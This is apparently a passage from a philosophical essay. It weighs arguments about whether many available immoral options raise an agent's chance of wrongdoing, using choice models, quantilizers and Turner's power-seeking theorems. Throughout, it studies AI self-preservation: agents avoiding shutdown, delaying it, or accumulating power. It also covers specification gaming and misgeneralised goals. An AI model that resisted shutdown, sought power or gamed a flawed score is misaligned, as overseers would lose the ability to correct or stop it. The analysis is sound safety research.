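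An AI also has many options between accepting shutdown and taking over the world. It might rank shutdown far above disempowering humanity and still prefer to delay the shutdown by an hour to finish some useful work. Thorstad's comparison does not rule this out, and showing that the delay would be wrong requires a fuller account of what the AI owes to the people in charge of it.

D'Alessandro expects that ordinary people who learned that their favourite moral theory condoned risking human extinction would count this as strong evidence against the theory. The weak point in his argument is that it assumes an AI that would not, without estimating how likely we are to build one. He warns only that we cannot rely on an AI to have our common sense. An AI with even a little doubt about its own principles would have strong moral reasons to accept shutdown. D'Alessandro notes that safety measures are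 usually reversible and extinction is not, and an AI could reason the same way.

Barrington's argument for absolute constraints can be used the same way. If an AI wants to kill millions of people, either we want that too or the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from ours. Suppose that beforehand the chance that we want it was one in a million and the chance of misalignment was one in a hundred. After learning that one of the two is true, we should think misalignment 10,000 times as likely as the alternative. An AI that found itself planning a massacre could apply this calculation to itself and conclude that it had probably made a mistake.

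Rather than rely on the AI's humility, Barrington would give it an absolute duty not to interfere with its shutdown button and another to comply once somebody presses it. The AI could still prefer that nobody press it. Barrington admits that such a system would look for loopholes, so designers would have to word the duties precisely. Another difficulty, raised by D'Alessandro, is that a safety rule may forbid the only way to fulfill some other duty, leaving it unclear what an agent with both should do.

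### Imperfect moral agents

Neither Thorstad's learner nor D'Alessandro's anti-natalist has to be perfect, and once an agent can go wrong, the number of wrong options may matter. It matters most under maximising consequentialism. Suppose that Thorstad can help the old lady in a thousand ways, exactly one of which is best, and that their outcomes differ too little for him to notice. He knows that he should help, so he picks one of these ways at random. The probability that he acts wrongly is then 999 in 1,000, which is the share of wrong options among the ways of helping. But his mistake is only to cross at a slightly less than ideal pace, and on a satisficing view that asks only for a decent job of helping, he does nothing wrong. From the count, we can predict that he will fall short of the best option, but not whether he will commit robbery.

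Under moral uncertainty, an option's chance of being wrong depends on how confident the agent is in each moral theory. Suppose someone could take a stranger's car to get a bleeding man to hospital. She is 60 per cent confident in maximising consequentialism, which requires taking the car because that has the best outcome, and 40 per cent confident in a strict rule against theft. By her own estimate, taking the car has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and leaving it has a 60 per cent chance. Adding a thousand options that both theories forbid would not change these figures. Barrington suggests that such uncertainty may favour obeying a constraint when the violation would be particularly severe and the gain relatively slight. This is a much stronger reason against committing murder for a small benefit than against taking a car to save a life.

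Many moral errors are also far from random. An inquisitor who believes that burning a heretic will save her soul may be conscientious in everything else he does. He mistakes one terrible act for a duty, and he would burn her however many other wrong options he had. D'Alessandro's AI is like this if its moral theory is false. To predict what either of them will do, we need to know which false belief they hold.

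The number of immoral options is a more plausible predictor of choice when an agent misjudges options one at a time, because each additional immoral option is another one it could mistake for right. How much the risk grows depends on how likely the agent is to misjudge each one.

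## How weights and selection turn a share into a probability

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of mistaking any one immoral option for a permissible one, and that these mistakes are independent. With n immoral options, the chance that it misjudges at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 0.3 per cent with three immoral options and 63 per cent with 999. If p is one in a million, it is only 0.1 per cent even with 999. An agent that misjudges an immoral option may still choose a permissible one that it prefers.

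To combine the number of options with the agent's tendency to take each of them, we can give every option a weight, the factor by which the agent's values raise or lower its probability. If one option has twice the weight of another, the agent is twice as likely to take it. The total weight of the immoral options is their number times their average weight, and the same goes for the moral (that is, permissible) options. Dividing one total by the other gives

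odds of an immoral choice = (number of immoral options / number of moral options) × (average weight of immoral options / average weight of moral options).

The odds are the probability of an immoral choice divided by the probability of a moral one, so odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 75 per cent. At the kerb, Thorstad can commit one of three crimes or help the old lady. If the crimes have on average 1/300 of the weight of helping, the odds are 3 × 1/300 = 1/100, and he commits a crime about 1 per cent of the time. With 9,999 crimes of the same average weight, the odds are about 33 and the probability is 97 per cent. The probability equals the share of immoral options only if immoral and moral options have the same average weight.

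This formula treats all options as equally likely before the agent's values are taken into account. If they aren't, we use a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before values or selection affect it. We then replace the number of options in each group with the group's base probability, and average the weights using the same distribution. A base distribution might describe the agent's habits, or what other people do in the same situation. If blackmail almost never occurs to anyone on this street, a thousand ways of blackmailing the old lady add almost nothing to the odds of an immoral choice.

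One can choose weights to fit any behaviour, so no observation could refute the formula. It predicts behaviour only once someone specifies where the weights come from and whether they stay the same when the list of options changes.

### Weights that depend on value

An agent that chooses uniformly at random gives every option the same weight. If it has 999 immoral options and one moral one, it does wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

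The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a more realistic rule in 1959. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) states his choice axiom in two parts. First, suppose someone can help, rob or walk past. The axiom implies that, on the occasions when he either helps or robs, he helps the same fraction of the time as he would if those were his only options. Second, if he never takes an option from a short list, he never takes it from a longer list that includes the short one. Luce showed that anyone who obeys the axiom behaves as if each option had a fixed weight and its probability were proportional to that weight. An extra option can therefore lower the others' probabilities, but it can't change the ratios between them.

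Luce's rule does not say how weight depends on value. The most common choice is an exponential, which gives the softmax rule, also called the logit rule:

probability of an option ∝ base probability × exp(β × value).

β measures how strongly value affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent follows the base distribution, and as β grows it settles on whatever it values most. One reason for using an exponential is that it achieves the highest average value of any distribution that departs from the base distribution by the same amount, measured by relative entropy.

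Suppose the base distribution is uniform, and the agent values its one moral option more than each of 999 immoral options by the same gap. The odds of an immoral choice are then 999 × exp(−β × gap). A moral choice is more likely than an immoral one only if β × gap exceeds ln 999, which is about 6.9. The table compares this agent with one that has 999,999 immoral options.

| β × value gap | Chance of an immoral choice, 999 immoral options | Chance of an immoral choice, 999,999 immoral options |
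|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 87% | 99.99% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

At a gap of 10, someone who knew the agent's values but not the length of its list could badly mispredict what it would do. But the gap needed to offset a longer list grows slowly. Making the list a thousand times longer only raises the break-even point from 6.9 to 13.8, and an agent with a gap of 20 is fairly safe with either list.

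Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, a gap of 101. Whether that gap is large depends on β. If β is 1, he would need about 7 × 10⁴³ equally tempting ways of robbing the old lady to be as likely to rob her as to help. If β is 0.01, he commits one of his three original crimes 37 per cent of the time. If he reliably acts on his values, β is large, and adding any realistic number of crimes to his options makes no practical difference to what he chooses.

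The calculation also assumes that every extra crime is as attractive as the first, which is rarely true. Suppose that, after multiplying by β, the most tempting crime has a gap of 10 and the gap grows by 1 with each further crime. Each weight is then smaller than the last by a factor of about 2.7. Even an infinite list of crimes has only 1.58 times the weight of the first, so the chance of an immoral choice never exceeds about 0.007 per cent. Under softmax, a large number of immoral options is therefore dangerous only if many of them are about equally tempting.

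A strict constraint sets the weight of every immoral option to zero, so the odds of an immoral choice are zero with 999 such options or a billion. This holds whether or not morality really contains strict constraints. A heavy penalty only lowers each immoral option's value. If it lowers the value until β × gap is 20, a billion such options raise the chance of an immoral choice to 67 per cent.

If immoral options have zero weight, the formula divides zero by zero when every option is immoral, so it's unclear what the agent would do. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) shows that, under Luce's axiom, the options an agent ever chooses from a list are the best ones on that list according to some preference. An agent with a constraint can therefore rank all immoral options below all permissible ones and choose at random, by weight, among the highest-ranked options available. If every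 option is immoral, it chooses one of the least bad.

The constraint excludes only options the agent recognises as immoral. If the agent fails to recognise one immoral option in a thousand, about one of the 999 immoral options will remain available on average, and whether the agent chooses it will depend on its ordinary values.

### Errors in estimating value

An agent with good values may still misjudge how good each option is. Suppose it estimates each option's value with some random error and picks the option with the highest estimate. Even if nearly all its errors about crimes are too small to matter, it will choose a crime if it overestimates just one by enough. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of crimes on the list.

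How much larger the largest error gets depends on the distribution of errors. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of n errors is roughly the level that a single error exceeds with probability 1/n. That level is 3.1 standard deviations for a thousand options, 4.8 for a million and 6.0 for a billion. It grows roughly as √(2 ln n), although this formula gives somewhat high values at these sizes (3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million). Going from a thousand options to a million therefore makes the largest error only about 50% larger.

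The agent may underrate helping as well as overrate a crime. When both errors are included, an agent with 999 immoral options is as likely to do wrong as right if its moral option is truly better by 3.2 standard deviations. With 999,999 immoral options, that gap rises to about 4.9. An agent with a gap of 5 does wrong about 5 per cent of the time with 999 immoral options and 45 per cent of the time with 999,999.

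Softmax is itself a model of this kind. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right-hand tail, then choosing the option with the highest estimate gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The largest of n Gumbel errors grows as ln n, which is why the break-even gap in the table was ln 999. A softmax gap of 10 equals 7.8 standard deviations of these errors and leaves a 4.3 per cent chance of an immoral choice. With the same options and values, but normal errors of the same standard deviation, the chance is below one in 50,000 because very large errors are much rarer.

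Thorstad thinks a hypothetical superintelligence is no more likely than he is to be swayed by how many dastardly outcomes it could bring about, because such facts do not figure in its psychology in the right way. But in these models, the number of immoral options can affect what an error-prone agent chooses even if the agent doesn't know the number, because each additional crime is one more option whose value it might greatly overestimate. To defend his claim for such an agent, Thorstad would have to argue that its errors are small compared with how strongly it prefers doing right. That is plausible for the crimes he lists, but it doesn't follow from the agent's having good values.

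The agent can also correct for its own errors. If it knows that robberies are nearly always terrible, it should distrust any estimate that makes one look wonderful. Suppose the true values of the crimes have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best correction then keeps a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average, so a robbery that seems 5 units better than the average crime counts as 1 unit better. If the agent knows that the crimes are all equally bad, the correction removes its errors about them entirely, and adding more crimes no longer increases the risk.

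Whether the errors are independent matters at least as much as how large they are. An agent who wrongly believes that the old lady wants to give her purse away will overrate every way of taking it. If 999 ways of robbing her share a single error, the agent has only one chance of going wrong instead of 999. At a gap of 5, the chance of robbery then falls from about 5 per cent to 0.02 per cent, the same as if there were only one way to rob her.

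### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu raised a problem about near-identical options in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) works through the usual example, in which a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller doesn't care about. Luce's rule keeps the ratio between car and blue bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally likely, so each option gets a third. The chance of taking the car therefore falls from 50 to 33 per cent. A more sensible prediction is 50 per cent for the car and 25 for each bus.

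In the street example, the same fault can make a mostly decent man seem almost certain to rob the old lady. Suppose helping has weight 9 and robbing has weight 1, so he robs her one time in ten. If we now list robbery as a thousand slightly different acts, each with weight 1, he robs her 99 per cent of the time.

One of two common remedies is to let the agent choose a kind of action first and then a version of it. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses a related model for guesses about people's favourite pets. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.) The possible guesses are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats. A logit model gives "dog" a probability of one half when the only alternative is "cat", and one third when "feline" is added. The paper's alternative, called a dichotomy model,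 leaves "dog" at one half. The other remedy is to keep the softmax or Luce rule and divide each action's base probability among its versions. If robbery has a base probability of one half, each of its thousand versions gets one two-thousandth, and the man again robs the old lady one time in ten.

Both remedies require someone to decide which options are versions of the same thing. Blackmail and robbery overlap because both appeal to a wish for money, but a man who shrinks from violence might still blackmail someone. The effect of adding an option depends on what people would have chosen without it. A red bus takes passengers from the blue bus. Similarly, if blackmail attracts only people who would otherwise have robbed the old lady, adding it changes which crime they commit but not how many people commit one. It makes an immoral choice more likely only if some of those who now blackmail her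 would otherwise have done something permissible.

Luce's axiom also fails as a description of people. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites work showing that adding near-duplicates, similar options or dominated decoys (options plainly worse than one already on the list) changes the ratios in which people choose between the original options. A decoy can make the option that beats it more attractive, even if nobody chooses the decoy. If moral choices worked the same way, adding the option to rob an old lady and push her over might make robbing her without pushing her seem more acceptable. Whether the number of immoral options mattered would then depend on the comparisons they prompted, which no fixed set of weights can represent.

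The paper tests the axiom on Jev, an AI model that receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Users tend to assume that an option's probability depends only on the text and that option. Earlier studies found that language models are sensitive to the order and wording of the options. Rewriting the list can therefore change the weights such a model gives the options, even if no one has changed the model's values.

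### Selecting the highest score

So far the weights have come from the agent's own values. A search process that scores options and keeps the best ones also weights each option by its chance of being kept. Selection pressure is how strongly the process favors high-scoring options. By the odds formula, selection raises the chance of an immoral choice if immoral options are more likely on average to be kept than moral ones, and lowers it if they are less likely. If both are equally likely to be kept, the chance stays at the immoral options' share under the base distribution, however strong the selection pressure is.

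Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, study a case in which immoral options are more likely to survive. An AI system searches for the commercial strategy with the highest apparent risk-adjusted return. Some strategies are unethical, in the paper's sense that customers, regulators or others might later penalise the company for using them, for instance with fines or boycotts. One of the paper's examples is a 2018 British newspaper report that several motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than to a "John Smith" whose other details were identical. A pricing system might find such a strategy profitable without anyone asking it to discriminate.

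The search favors unethical strategies because the AI scores strategies before subtracting any penalties companies would pay. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable on average after penalties, the unethical ones' average score is higher by the average penalty. Under mild conditions, their scores also vary more, because the penalties vary. Beale and colleagues write Δ for the difference in average score and γ for the proportional increase in spread.

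They measure the effect of the search with an "unethical odds ratio", Υ. If η is the share of strategies that are unethical and p is the probability that the AI chooses one of them,

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

Υ, the second factor in the odds formula, is the ratio of average weights. Choosing at random gives Υ = 1. If Υ is 10, a 5 per cent share becomes a probability of about 35 per cent, and a 1 per cent share becomes about 9 per cent.

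In one of their simulated cases, the AI tests 10,000 strategies, of which 10 per cent are unethical. Scores are normally distributed, and those of unethical strategies are half a standard deviation higher on average, with 20 per cent more spread. The AI then chooses an unethical strategy 86.8 per cent of the time, which makes Υ about 59.

The approximation for the largest of n normal draws shows why. The best of the 9,000 ethical strategies scores about 3.7 standard deviations above the ethical average. The best of the 1,000 unethical ones would score about 3.1 if they had no advantage. With their higher average and extra spread, it scores 0.5 + 1.2 × 3.1, or about 4.2. Being nine times as numerous raises the best ethical score by only 0.6 standard deviations, while the higher average and extra spread raise the best unethical score by 1.1. The AI would choose an unethical strategy 41 per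 cent of the time if those strategies had only the higher average, and 54 per cent of the time if they had only the extra spread.

The result depends on very high scores being rare. Beale and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed scores, p approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows if the unethical ones have any advantage in average or spread. This holds for any fixed share of unethical strategies, however small. The result is different for fat-tailed scores, which include a fair number of extreme values. If the chance of a score above x falls off as x to the power −ν, then Υ approaches (1 + γ) to the power ν, and the difference in averages stops mattering. At ν = 7, this limit is 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and 17 if γ is 0.5.

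In a simulation with fat tails (ν = 4) and everything else unchanged, the AI chooses an unethical strategy 20.7 per cent of the time instead of 86.8 per cent. The largest of n scores here grows as the fourth root of n, so having nine times as many ethical strategies as unethical ones multiplies the best ethical score by about 1.7, while the extra spread multiplies the best unethical score by only 1.2. With fat tails the outcome depends largely on luck, and the larger group has more chances to be lucky, whereas with thin tails a small systematic advantage is decisive. For an unlimited number of strategies in the fat-tailed case, the formula gives a 19 per cent chance of an unethical choice, although the paper puts the limit at about 15 per cent.

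The effect reverses if the ethical strategies have the advantage. Suppose a designer subtracts enough from the score of every unethical strategy that the ethical ones have the higher average and the greater spread, by the same amounts as before. The best ethical strategy scores about 4.9 and the best unethical one about 3.1. The AI chooses an unethical strategy far less than 10 per cent of the time, and the probability falls towards zero as it tests more strategies. If the deduction exactly matched the hidden penalties, neither group would have an advantage, and the probability would equal the unethical strategies' share, 10 per cent.

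It is hard to say in general whether more options make a searching agent more dangerous, because the answer depends on how the search scores them. A longer search will find better ways to cheat if cheating scores higher than honesty, and better ways to be honest if honesty scores higher. Similarly, when a developer trains many systems and keeps the one with the highest score, the risk of keeping a bad one depends on whether bad systems tend to score higher than good ones.

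Several assumptions limit how far the worked case applies to moral agents. A fraud that nobody could discover would carry no penalty, so it would count as ethical in the paper's sense, while a harmless practice that provoked a boycott would count as unethical. Unlike Thorstad at the kerb, the AI also attaches no value to acting ethically. Beale and colleagues claim only that such an AI is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy if its objective does not sufficiently account for the risk of penalties.

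The basic model also draws each score independently, but in practice similar strategies tend to have similar scores. An exact copy of a strategy has the same score as the original, so adding it cannot raise the maximum. Choosing the highest-scoring strategy therefore avoids Debreu's problem, as long as copies share any errors in their scores. The number of effectively independent strategies matters more than the number listed. The paper suggests estimating it by measuring how far apart two strategies must be before an extreme score for one gives no information about the other's score.

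Beale and colleagues also suggest using the principle to find unethical strategies. If these collect near the top of the ranking, a company or regulator can look for them there instead of checking thousands of strategies by hand. In the normal case above, 10 per cent of the 10,000 strategies are unethical, but the share averages 39 per cent among the top 200 and reaches 87 per cent at the very top.

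### Quantilizers

That pattern suggests choosing at random among the good options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea as the "quantilizer" (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a base distribution over actions, which might describe how likely a human would be to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from a top fraction, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10 per cent.

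Write q for the top fraction, measured by base probability and not by number of actions. Every action above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and every action below it gets probability zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma. If harmful actions have a total base probability of e, adding up their new probabilities gives

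chance of harm ≤ e / q.

If one action in a thousand under the base distribution is harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer does harm at most 1 per cent of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 10 per cent. At q = 0.001 the bound is 100 per cent, so it no longer limits harm. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is the limiting case as q approaches zero, so it has no such guarantee.

The number of harmful actions does not appear in the bound. Suppose the base distribution describes ordinary people at the kerb, who commit a crime once in 10,000 crossings. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour commits a crime at most once in 1,000 crossings, whether there are three possible crimes or 9,999. If the base distribution were instead uniform over the 9,999 crimes and one way of helping, e would be 0.9999 and the bound would be useless. The choice of base distribution can therefore keep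 the probability of harm low even when most options are harmful, as strong moral values do in the softmax model.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the harmful actions score above the cut-off. If only some do, the chance of harm is e/q times the fraction that do. Quantilizing makes harm more likely than under the base distribution if that fraction exceeds q, and less likely if it is below q. In the simulated market with 10 per cent unethical strategies, drawing uniformly from the top 2 per cent gives an unethical strategy 39 per cent of the time. That is well below the 87 per cent from always choosing the top strategy, but nearly four times the 10 per cent from picking any strategy at random.

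The same reasoning limits expected costs as well as probabilities. MIRI reports Taylor's result that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of following the base distribution, and that no other strategy with this limit does better. Carey examines when such a guarantee extends to overall performance. He supposes that the agent's explicit score omits some requirements that human demonstrations satisfy well enough. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the score can overstate true performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can understate performance by any amount, either imitating the humans or maximising the score gives a better guarantee.

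Carey also tried quantilizers in three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In the first, a car had to reach a finishing line, but its score measured how far to the right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but it was scored on leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised these scores parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot fall over and trapped the ball. Quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in all three games.

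The quantilizers did less well against an agent that imitated the human players. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Of the three games, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers also learned from a limited number of recorded games and only approximated the distribution in the theorem, so their results are not a strict test of it. The games contained nothing immoral, so the results bear on the chance of wrongdoing only to the extent that wrongdoing also comes from pursuing a flawed score.

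MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. The bound shows one way repetition can cause trouble. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, each harmless on its own, and people would complete all ten by chance once in a hundred million attempts. If the agent uses a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step, every step can become ten times as likely and the whole plan up to ten billion times as likely, so the bound no longer rules it out. Carey treats a complete policy, a rule for acting throughout the game, as a single action. If the agent quantilizes once over whole policies, the harmful plan becomes at most ten times as likely, or one in ten million.

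## Theorems that count possible values: power-seeking and shutdown

So far we have mostly held an agent's values fixed and varied its options. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues instead fix what an agent can do and count the value functions under which each action would be best. They prove that actions tend to be best under fewer value functions if they leave the agent with fewer options later, the extreme case being to let someone switch it off.

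### Why shutdown loses the count

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. The rewards are its value function, and a discount rate says how much less it cares about later rewards than about earlier ones. A small example has a starting point with two exits:

- The left exit leads to a single state, Off. The only arrow out of Off leads back to Off, so an agent that enters stays there for ever.
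- The right exit leads to a room with two states, A and B. The agent can stay in either one or cross to the other.

Suppose the agent cares only about the long run, and we give the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to Off, A and B in some order. Off is best in two of the six possible orders, because it gets the 3. In the other four, A or B gets the 3, so the agent does best by entering the room and settling in whichever one has it.

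The proof starts with any value function that makes Off best and exchanges the numbers on Off and A, which makes entering the room best. Different value functions stay different after this swap, so at least as many make entering the room best as make Off best. The swap works because the room contains a relabelled copy of what lies behind the left exit: staying in A for ever is just like staying in Off for ever, except for the name of the state. B provides a second copy, which is why the ratio is two to one in favour of the room. With a hundred such states in the room, it would be a hundred to one.

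In general, suppose one action leads to a region containing a relabelled copy of whatever a second action leads to, and the agent can reach each region only through the corresponding action. Then, for every discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of any value function favour the first action as favour the second. "At least as many" allows a tie, so the popular summary that "most" value functions favour keeping options open is slightly too strong. The theorem also covers an observer who is unsure of the agent's rewards, if we rearrange the observer's whole probability distribution over value functions.

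A choice that leads to more outcomes isn't always best under most assignments of values. Suppose the room offers only two gambles, a 70 per cent chance of A with a 30 per cent chance of B, or the reverse. Off is best in four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to A, B and Off, although the room offers two prospects and Off only one. The theorem does not apply because neither gamble is a relabelled copy of a guaranteed outcome.

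Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the value an agent could obtain from it by acting as well as possible, averaged over the value functions the agent might have. (They leave out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and rescale the result.) They prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second on most rearrangements. This definition does not guarantee that the best action leads to more power. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is more often the best one.

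Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state like Off. Turner and colleagues therefore expect agents that maximise average reward to stop people from deactivating them if they physically can. They also conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said he thought only a very small set of objective functions would avoid catastrophe if an AI used them to grade outcomes and pursued the best outcome.

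Thorstad objects that this moves too quickly from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. Power could be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent could pursue some power without pursuing nearly enough to disempower everyone permanently. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would pursue that much power. A tendency to avoid shutdown matters mainly for whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them.

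### Agents that do not maximise

The 2021 theorems assume agents that always take the best action, and trained systems may fall well short of that. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any decision-making procedure with a setting that someone could change, such as a utility function or something much cruder. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing the setting can redirect it from the first to the second.

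Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for most settings, retargetable procedures end up in the larger set of outcomes. One of their examples is a procedure that reads a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the procedure from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. The procedure has no goals and does not maximise anything. Staying alive usually leaves more outcomes open than dying, so they conclude that retargetable procedures tend to seek power.

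The example with Off and the room shows why the agent doesn't need to maximise. Suppose it picks at random among the states that it values at 2 or more. If Off is worth 1, the agent is certain to enter the room. If Off is worth 2 or 3, Off and one state in the room are good enough, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. Averaged over the six orders, it ends up in Off a third of the time, as the maximiser does.

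Turner and Tadepalli contrast these procedures with a "stubborn" one, which chooses A whatever its setting. A moral agent with a strict constraint against crime is similarly stubborn, because no change to its other preferences would make it rob anyone. But someone who could edit its list of forbidden acts could redirect it. Whether an agent counts as retargetable therefore depends on which facts about it we treat as settings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* describes its results as tendencies across settings and does not address which setting a particular agent has.

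### Thorstad's reply

This gap is the basis of what Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of rearrangement. He takes an environment from Turner and colleagues with eight states: a starting point, a shutdown state, and two rooms, each with an entrance and two inner states. He imagines an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown at 3, the inner states of the left room at 2, the inner states of the right room at 1, and everything else at 0.

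The agent goes left if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, and right if we swap it with one of the 1s. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice under only about 19 per cent of all rearrangements. But the original agent still shuts itself down every time, because it maximises its own values and not rearrangements of them.

Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the theorems relevant is to read them as showing that this agent was lucky. With a slightly different design or training environment, it could easily have had one of the other value functions, so anyone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He points out that the theorems can't support this claim by themselves, because the model doesn't include training or the learning of values.

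Thorstad also doubts that the claim is true of agents that can learn values reasonably well and whose training environments are imperfect but sensibly chosen. He uses himself as an example, standing at the kerb with an old lady he could help or rob. Perhaps some people have valued robbing her above helping her, but he writes that "it is by more than the grace of God" that he avoids such values, however many crimes one adds to the list of options.

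As we saw, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange his four numbers put a crime on top. Thorstad mostly discusses involutions, which are rearrangements that only swap numbers in pairs. There are ten, including the one that swaps nothing. Four leave helping where it is, and the other six swap it with a crime. The first two rows of the table give these figures and show how they rise as the list of crimes gets longer. The last row covers rearrangements with at most one swap, and only between options next to each other in the original ranking.

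| Rearrangements counted | Crime on top, 3 crimes | Crime on top, 9 crimes | Crime on top, 9,999 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 75% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Swaps in pairs | 60% | 72% | 99% |
| At most one swap of neighbours | 25% | 10% | 0.01% |

In the last row, the figure falls as crimes are added, because only the swap between helping and the least bad crime ranks a crime first. Each further crime adds one more swap that keeps helping first. The man at the kerb has the same values in all nine cells. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how agents come to have the wrong values, which the theorems don't address.

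Known errors in training look more like near misses than like shuffles. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had gone along with success during training, so the learned goal was closer to the intended one than a goal involving some random object would have been. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and meet more varied environments.

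A near miss can still be dangerous. In another of his examples, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as possible. That was close to sensible harvesting in training, but it led to deforestation elsewhere. So the bottom row is not a forecast either, because it describes errors that respect the agent's original ranking, whereas an error in training may put a disastrous option next to a good one because the two were indistinguishable in training.

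Thorstad answers that the degree of misalignment matters. Nearly any system will be misaligned to some extent, since even one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values some other goal enough to outweigh it. He is right that a list of minor training errors doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. But his conclusion assumes that the learner has a fair capacity for moral learning, and someone who thinks training will instil competence much more reliably than decency will reject that assumption.

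### Dreamland

In his other main objection, Thorstad accepts the counting and uses it to get the opposite result. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most rearrangements favour entering Dreamland at least as much as entering either room.

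Suppose we replace Off in the small example with Dreamland, a set of eight dream states, and keep the room with A and B. If all ten states have different values and the agent cares only about the long run, the highest value falls in Dreamland in 80 per cent of the rearrangements, whereas Off had the highest value in 33 per cent. To people outside, an agent in Dreamland would look much like one they had switched off.

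Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. In that case, we could easily avert the danger by telling artificial agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the dream states about equally, a response for which Thorstad has considerable sympathy. But if eight dream states should count as one because the agent would hardly distinguish them, we can't use the number of states behind an exit to predict how likely the agent is to choose it.

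A defender could reply that real outcomes differ in ways that dream states don't. An agent in the world could build cities, cure diseases or cover a desert with solar panels, and most agents would care which. If we count only differences that agents are likely to care about, we may still find more outcomes outside Dreamland than inside it. This reply seems reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim to assume nothing about the agent's values, because the count now depends on a view about which differences matter to agents. For example, an agent that cared only about sheep might find more outcomes that differ in ways it cares about inside Dreamland than outside it.

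Any theorem that treats the values of different states as unrelated has the same problem. In the discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter who agreed with Gallow's conclusion objected that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. If all eight dream states always had the same value, Dreamland would win as often as Off, one time in three.

### Counting as a measure of ignorance

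The theorems can still be useful when we don't know an agent's values. The proportion of possible value functions that favour an action may then be our best estimate of how likely the agent is to take it. This estimate reflects our ignorance of the agent, so it becomes less useful as we learn more about what the agent values. It matters for AI to the extent that training fails to settle what a system values.

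Suppose that training gives an agent decent values 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives it a random rearrangement of them. If the agent has three crimes and one other option available, it prefers a crime with probability 1% × 3/4, or 0.75 per cent. With 9,999 crimes, the probability rises to just under 1 per cent, and adding more crimes can't raise it above that. If training fails half the time, the same increase in the number of crimes raises the probability from 37.5 to almost 50 per cent. In both cases, the reliability of training matters far more than the number of crimes.

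Thorstad made a related point in 2024, criticising the theorems for assuming almost nothing about designers. He wants to know what will happen given the choices that human designers will make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows, at most, that designers should use some judgement. He allows that choosing the right rewards may be hard, but thinks this needs its own argument.

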